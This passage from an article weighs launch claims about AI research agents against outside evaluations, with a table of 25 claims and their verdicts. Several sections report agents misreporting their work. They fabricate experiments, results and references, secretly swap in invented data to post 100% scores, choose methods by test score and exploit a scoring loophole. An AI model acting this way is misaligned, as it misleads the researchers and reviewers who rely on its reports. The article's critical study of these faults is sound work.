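Designing experiments and learning from them is close to what the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst, so the TasteVal result is evidence of improvement. However, TasteVal's tasks have scores, and the model does not have to choose the problem or write a paper. The pace of progress also depends on the measure. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the amount of computing they need. The doubling time is about 14.6 months when measured by their final scores, and it has not shortened. Sherburn has kept the tasks private so that future models cannot train on them, which also makes the result harder for others to check.

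Other tests from the autumn are less favourable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch's trial of AI models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met an average of 65% of the requirements. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning projects in which agents had twelve hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

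The harshest result comes from a test of nine AI agents on questions from US national laboratories. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that the agents submitted 135 papers and that none met all the experts' requirements. Of the papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents described experiments they had never run. GPT-6 Astra did best. This account is second-hand, because the article is a machine-written summary of a story in The Decoder.

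Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their shadow evaluations on more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published any results from those runs. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have not had a shadow evaluation, and Astra and Fable 5.1 have not been tested on a version of InnovationEval based on a paper too recent for them to have seen. The same is true of the models that both companies released in November.

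Outsiders also have not tested the less restricted models that Anthropic's researchers use. Kirgis and colleagues were seeking access to Mythos 5 in August. A shadow evaluation with that model would be a much better test of what Anthropic says is happening inside the company.

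## Why do announcements and evaluations differ?

Outside tests of AI research skills mostly measured something other than what OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed. In other cases, outsiders examined the claim itself and reached a different conclusion from the developer's. The table lists the main launch claims roughly by date. "Came first" means the outside evidence existed before the announcement.

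| Launch claim | Outside check | Time between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab made 41 new materials (Nov 2023) | Chemists re-examined the X-ray patterns | 6 weeks | Withdrawn |
| The AI Scientist automates the whole research cycle (Aug 2024) | Researchers in Siegen ran it | 6 months | Held in a narrower form |
| The AI Scientist writes papers for $15 each (Aug 2024) | The same rerun | 6 months | Held in a narrower form |
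| Google's co-scientist solved a gene-transfer puzzle in two days (Feb 2025) | Unpublished experiments at Imperial College London | Came first | Held in a narrower form |
| AI CUDA Engineer makes operations 10 to 100 times faster (Feb 2025) | Users timed the kernels | 2 days | Withdrawn |
| Carl wrote peer-reviewed papers (Mar 2025) | Workshop reviews | Came first | Held in a narrower form |
| A Sakana paper passed peer review (Mar 2025) | Workshop reviews | Came first | Held in a narrower form |
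| Zochi passed peer review at ACL independently (May 2025) | None of its independence | – | Untested |
| Robin found a new treatment for blindness (May 2025) | Earlier papers on the same class of drug | Came first | Held in a narrower form |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (Oct 2025) | The keeper of the list replied | Days | Withdrawn |
| Kosmos does six months of work in a day (Nov 2025) | None | – | Untested |
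| Kosmos's conclusions are 79.4% accurate (Nov 2025) | Test of three hypotheses, too few to settle it | Same month | Untested |
| Locus outperforms human experts (Nov 2025) | None | – | Untested |
| FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours (Feb 2026) | Analysis of the first 103 papers | During the run | Held |
| FARS's papers match average conference submissions (2026) | One paper examined closely | A few months | Untested |
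| FARS writes better papers than earlier systems (2026) | Comparison graded by language models | Same year | Held in a narrower form |
| Sakana's automated reviewer matches humans (Mar 2026) | None | – | Untested |
| Claude ran an open-ended research project end to end (Apr 2026) | None | – | Untested |
| Google's co-scientist found new targets for liver scarring (2026) | Papers from 1999 and 2015 on both working targets | Came first | Failed |
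| Claude designed binders for 14 of 15 proteins (Aug 2026) | None beyond tests Anthropic ordered | – | Untested |
| OpenAI built an AI research intern (Sep 2026) | None | – | Untested |
| Claude discovered a new enzyme system (Sep 2026) | A biologist said he already knew of it | Within 5 days | Held in a narrower form |
| Claude found the enzyme system and the 3-SAT algorithm by itself (Sep and Oct 2026) | None | – | Untested |
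| Claude found the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds (Oct 2026) | A cryptographer reproduced the result | About 2 weeks at most | Held |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Oct 2026) | Lean, then simpler proofs by other researchers | 2 days | Held |

There is enough outside evidence to judge 15 of these 25 claims. Three held up as announced, eight held up in a narrower form, one failed, and developers withdrew three. A few causes explain most of the differences between announcements and evaluations, and more than one applies to several of the claims.

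### Successes without the number of attempts

If each paper a system writes has a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the chance that three papers are all rejected is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Three submissions therefore give about a 70% chance of at least one acceptance, and ten give about 98%.

A much worse system can do as well by submitting more papers. If only one in 20 of its papers is good enough, submitting 50 will still produce at least one acceptance 92% of the time. Both developers could truthfully announce that a conference had accepted a paper, and readers could not tell the systems apart without knowing how many papers each developer had submitted. These figures assume that papers succeed or fail independently. Papers from one system probably share faults, which makes at least one acceptance somewhat less likely.

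Developers can also drop attempts before submitting a paper and leave them out of their announcements. Sakana eventually published the number of drafts behind its workshop paper, but Intology has not done so for Zochi.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) shows how much selecting papers can raise a system's average score. The software, built at the University of Tokyo, takes a paper written by people, along with its code, and tries to improve on the method. It wrote six papers from each of three starting papers, and a team member who knew the field picked the best of each six. An automated reviewer gave the three chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 5.30 for all 18. The same reviewer gave Zochi's two public papers an average of 4.50, so the Tokyo software would have scored higher even without the selection. But Zochi's score also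 comes from papers that its developer chose to publish.

The team also needed about ten ideas to find one that worked. It cites a larger project, DeepScientist, whose developers reported 21 innovations from about 5,000 ideas.

### Selection inside the software

Software can also discard attempts without its user noticing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this in The AI Scientist-v2 and in Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that can work alone or with human feedback. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. It uses strings of coloured shapes and a hidden rule for which strings are valid, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

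Machine-learning researchers normally set some data aside as a test set. They choose between methods using other data, so the test score measures how well the chosen method handles examples that played no part in the choice. If they choose by test score instead, some of the winning method's lead will be luck, so the published score will be too high.

Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They then reversed the test scores, so the best experiment had the worst test score, and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. The table shows the results of 200 trials under each condition.

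| System and test scores | Chose the best experiment | Chose the worst experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist-v2, original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist-v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

With reversed scores, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment with the highest test score about half the time, even though that experiment ranked last on every other score. Test scores clearly influence what both systems report. The study does not show how much this influence inflates the scores in real papers, where an experiment's test results seldom contradict all its other results.

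Luo and colleagues gave the systems three other opportunities to inflate their results. In one test, they added errors to the data so that no method should have scored much above 80%, or 70% in some runs. Neither system trained on the test set, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, apparently because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set. Its papers did not always disclose the change. In another test, the systems had to choose from 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see earlier methods' scores, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list. The last test offered two equally valid measures of success, and neither system systematically reported the more favorable one.

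Such faults are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for them in research projects, half of which had the fault in question. (The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand.) From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. The share of faulty projects it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

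That is a large improvement, but human checks would still be necessary. If one project in ten had a fault, the model would flag about 8 faulty projects and 27 sound ones in every 100. Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require logs and code with every machine-written paper.

### Human work outside the headline

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask "how much human scientific work remains hidden in the result" and report it separately from correctness and novelty. Developers usually describe the period when the software runs unattended, but much of the human work comes before or after it. People built The AI Scientist's template, cleaned the data for Kosmos, chose the co-scientist's question and checked Zochi's code.

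Outsiders may classify a system differently than its developer does. Luo and colleagues list Carl and Zochi as research assistants rather than fully automated systems because experts had to approve the work before the experiments, before the writing and at the end. That description may fit the early Zochi better than the version that produced the ACL paper.

Developers may have reasons other than marketing for leaving out human work. Miyai and colleagues are unusually frank about their software's faults, yet they write that "humans were involved only in verifying the outputs". Elsewhere in the paper, they report that people selected the starting papers, adapted the code and rejected some of the software's ideas. Researchers who do such work every day may regard it as ordinary preparation, even though the software needed it.

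### Counts and scores in place of quality

A developer can count the papers or hypotheses its system has produced on launch day, but judging their quality requires specialists and sometimes takes years. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that generating many hypotheses does not by itself establish their scientific value. The same applies to the 10,000 "findings" credited to Kosmos.

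Software can raise its scores from automated reviewers without improving the research, even though those scores seem closer to measuring quality. Miyai and colleagues had automated reviewers comment on drafts so that the writing program could revise them. When a reviewer asked for more tests of which parts of the method mattered, the program often invented the tests and their results, and the score went up. The reviewer saw only the text, so it could not detect the fabrication. Two papers the team passed over had scored higher than the chosen one from the same batch, but they contained more invented numbers and claims.

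The team then gave the program better summaries of the real results and told it not to invent any. Two of the three chosen papers still described minor experiments that never took place. An earlier set of the program's papers also failed at Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are both authors and reviewers. The reviewers found the work technically sound, but they thought the improvements were small and the comparisons too few.

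An agent can reach a correct result through bad reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that three of five agents on open-ended tasks defended their choices with physically incorrect explanations. An evaluator who only checked the final answer against a known one would miss this, and a scientist who applied the explanation to a new problem could reach a wrong conclusion.

### Searches that stop too early

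In their claims about The AI Scientist's ideas, A-Lab's materials and the Erdős problems, developers assumed that what was missing from a search or catalogue was not yet known. A developer who hopes an idea is new has little reason to keep looking after a search finds nothing, while a critic has good reason to continue.

Better software has not removed this problem. Miyai and colleagues use the same search engine as Sakana and call their own novelty check "fragile and incomplete". Their software reads only the abstracts of the papers it finds and sometimes cites those papers where they are irrelevant.

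### Tests that favour the developer

A fault in a developer's own test can create a success that nobody intended, as it did for AI CUDA Engineer.

The Tokyo team caught a fault like this before publishing. One of its starting methods separates images of familiar kinds from images of unfamiliar kinds. By convention, the test program processes images in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The software changed the method to adjust its calculation for each image using statistics from the whole batch. Those statistics differ between the two kinds of batch, so they reveal which kind each image belongs to. The measured accuracy rose, but the gain would disappear if each batch contained both kinds. Miyai and colleagues write that an expert recognises the mistake immediately. Miyai had helped to develop the original method, and a team without such an expert might have announced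 the gain.

Developers have to make more choices when they compare their systems with rivals. In *ScientistOne*, a Google team audited its own system, also named ScientistOne, and four others. Each system wrote 15 papers on five problems in computer systems, such as sending data between clouds cheaply.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
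|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The Google team designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to problems that none of them was built for. This adaptation distorts two of The AI Scientist-v2's figures, those for broken rules and for the match between method and code. All five systems ran on Google's Gemini, which also powered the automated reviewer that rated ScientistOne's papers highest. Several team members had helped to develop that reviewer.

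The ranking depends on how rule violations are counted. On one problem, three systems used the same trick, rearranging a table in a way the scoring program did not detect. Five runs of a language model judged whether each paper had broken the rules, and a violation counted only if a majority flagged it. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's paper, but only two runs flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. If all three had counted, ScientistOne would have had one violation and AutoResearchClaw none, so ScientistOne would no longer have led on every check. The team disclosed this in a footnote.

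The individual faults do not depend on the ranking, and people confirmed every reported case of a false score, a broken rule or an invented reference. Four of the seven scores from The AI Scientist-v2 that could not be reproduced came from a different experiment, usually one with a better result. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Luo and colleagues, who had no competing system in their study, found a similar weakness in the same software.

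An audit can also make rivals look worse than they are. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared XCIENTIST, their system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with three others by checking whether each system's records supported its claims. Their main measure counted both contradicted claims and claims they could not verify. By that measure, 54% of the rivals' 344 entries had a problem, compared with 8% of XCIENTIST's 362.

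A language model with web access then rechecked the rivals' 172 unverifiable entries and found support for 113 of them and a contradiction in 34. After this check, the rivals' problem rate fell to 21%, and the rate for Wang and colleagues' system, XCIENTIST, fell to 2%. XCIENTIST still had the lower rate, but most of the apparent faults had been missing records. The recheck is imperfect evidence, because people who reviewed 20 of the audit's judgements agreed with 14.

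### Limits that stay in the paper

Developers often publish the facts that narrow their claims, but in a separate document from the announcement. Sakana's paper on AI CUDA Engineer reported a modest median speed-up, and FutureHouse's paper on Robin cited earlier research on the same class of drugs. Most readers see only the announcement or a news story based on it. The German broadcaster DW said that The AI Scientist works "without any human support", although Sakana's launch post mentions the starting code.

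*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the claim that The AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery as an example of one that should be narrowed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the software automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers and can write workshop-level ones under restricted conditions.

Sakana could have stated such limits in one sentence of its launch post by saying that people chose three papers from 37 machine-written drafts and that one scored high enough for a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. That sentence would have attracted less attention than "First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication".

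### Which claims outsiders check

The table is not a random sample of developers' claims. Outsiders have more reason to test a bold claim than a modest one, and a result that confirms an announcement is harder to publish. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI scientists, but it could be large. Suppose developers make 100 claims, of which 80 are accurate. Outsiders check all 20 inaccurate claims, because they sound too good, and 20 of the accurate ones. They publish every check that finds a fault but only half of those that don't. The published record then contains 20 refutations and 10 confirmations, so two thirds of the published checks find a fault although only a fifth of the claims are wrong.

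The bias can also favour developers. A company that releases nothing to test is rated "untested", while one that publishes its code risks being rated "failed". Sakana appears often in the table partly because it has released so much.

Evaluators also tend to test old versions. Beel and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a 2024 model, and Nusrat and Nusrat tested a version of Kosmos that Edison has since replaced. Miyai and colleagues object that the study by Luo and colleagues predates the use of modern coding agents in such systems. Testing an old version is the right way to judge what its developer said about it at the time, but applying the results to current software goes beyond the evidence, as announcements can too.

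Most of the outside tests are also small. A sample of ten papers, three hypotheses or two shadow evaluations can show that a fault occurs, but not how often.

Evaluators make mistakes too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 22 biology benchmark questions that could be answered from the supplied data. For four of them, the original data did not support the official answer, so an AI system that analysed the data correctly could have lost marks.

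Exaggerated claims come from human researchers too, not only from companies and machines. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider it common for researchers to claim more than their results support. They assembled more than 10,000 claims from ICLR and NeurIPS papers, with the evidence for each, to train a program that detects overstatement.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the table as an error rate for the industry, but they don't explain away the gaps, because much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Sakana counted its discarded drafts, Edison described its survey of seven scientists, and A-Lab's team published the correction to its list of materials.
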